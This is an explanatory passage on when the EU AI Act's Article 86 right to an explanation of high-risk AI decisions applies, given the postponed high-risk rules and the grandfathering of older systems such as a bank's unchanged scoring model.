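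It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The AI Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July 2026, postponed the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The postponed rules are in Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 86*, and the amendment did not postpone that chapter. The right therefore formally applies already, but it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems. Because the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, a company could argue that nobody can rely on the right before December 2027.

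If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act covers the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. On this wording, a private bank that keeps its old scoring model unchanged might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Its customers could still use the GDPR, but only if the bank fully automates the decision.
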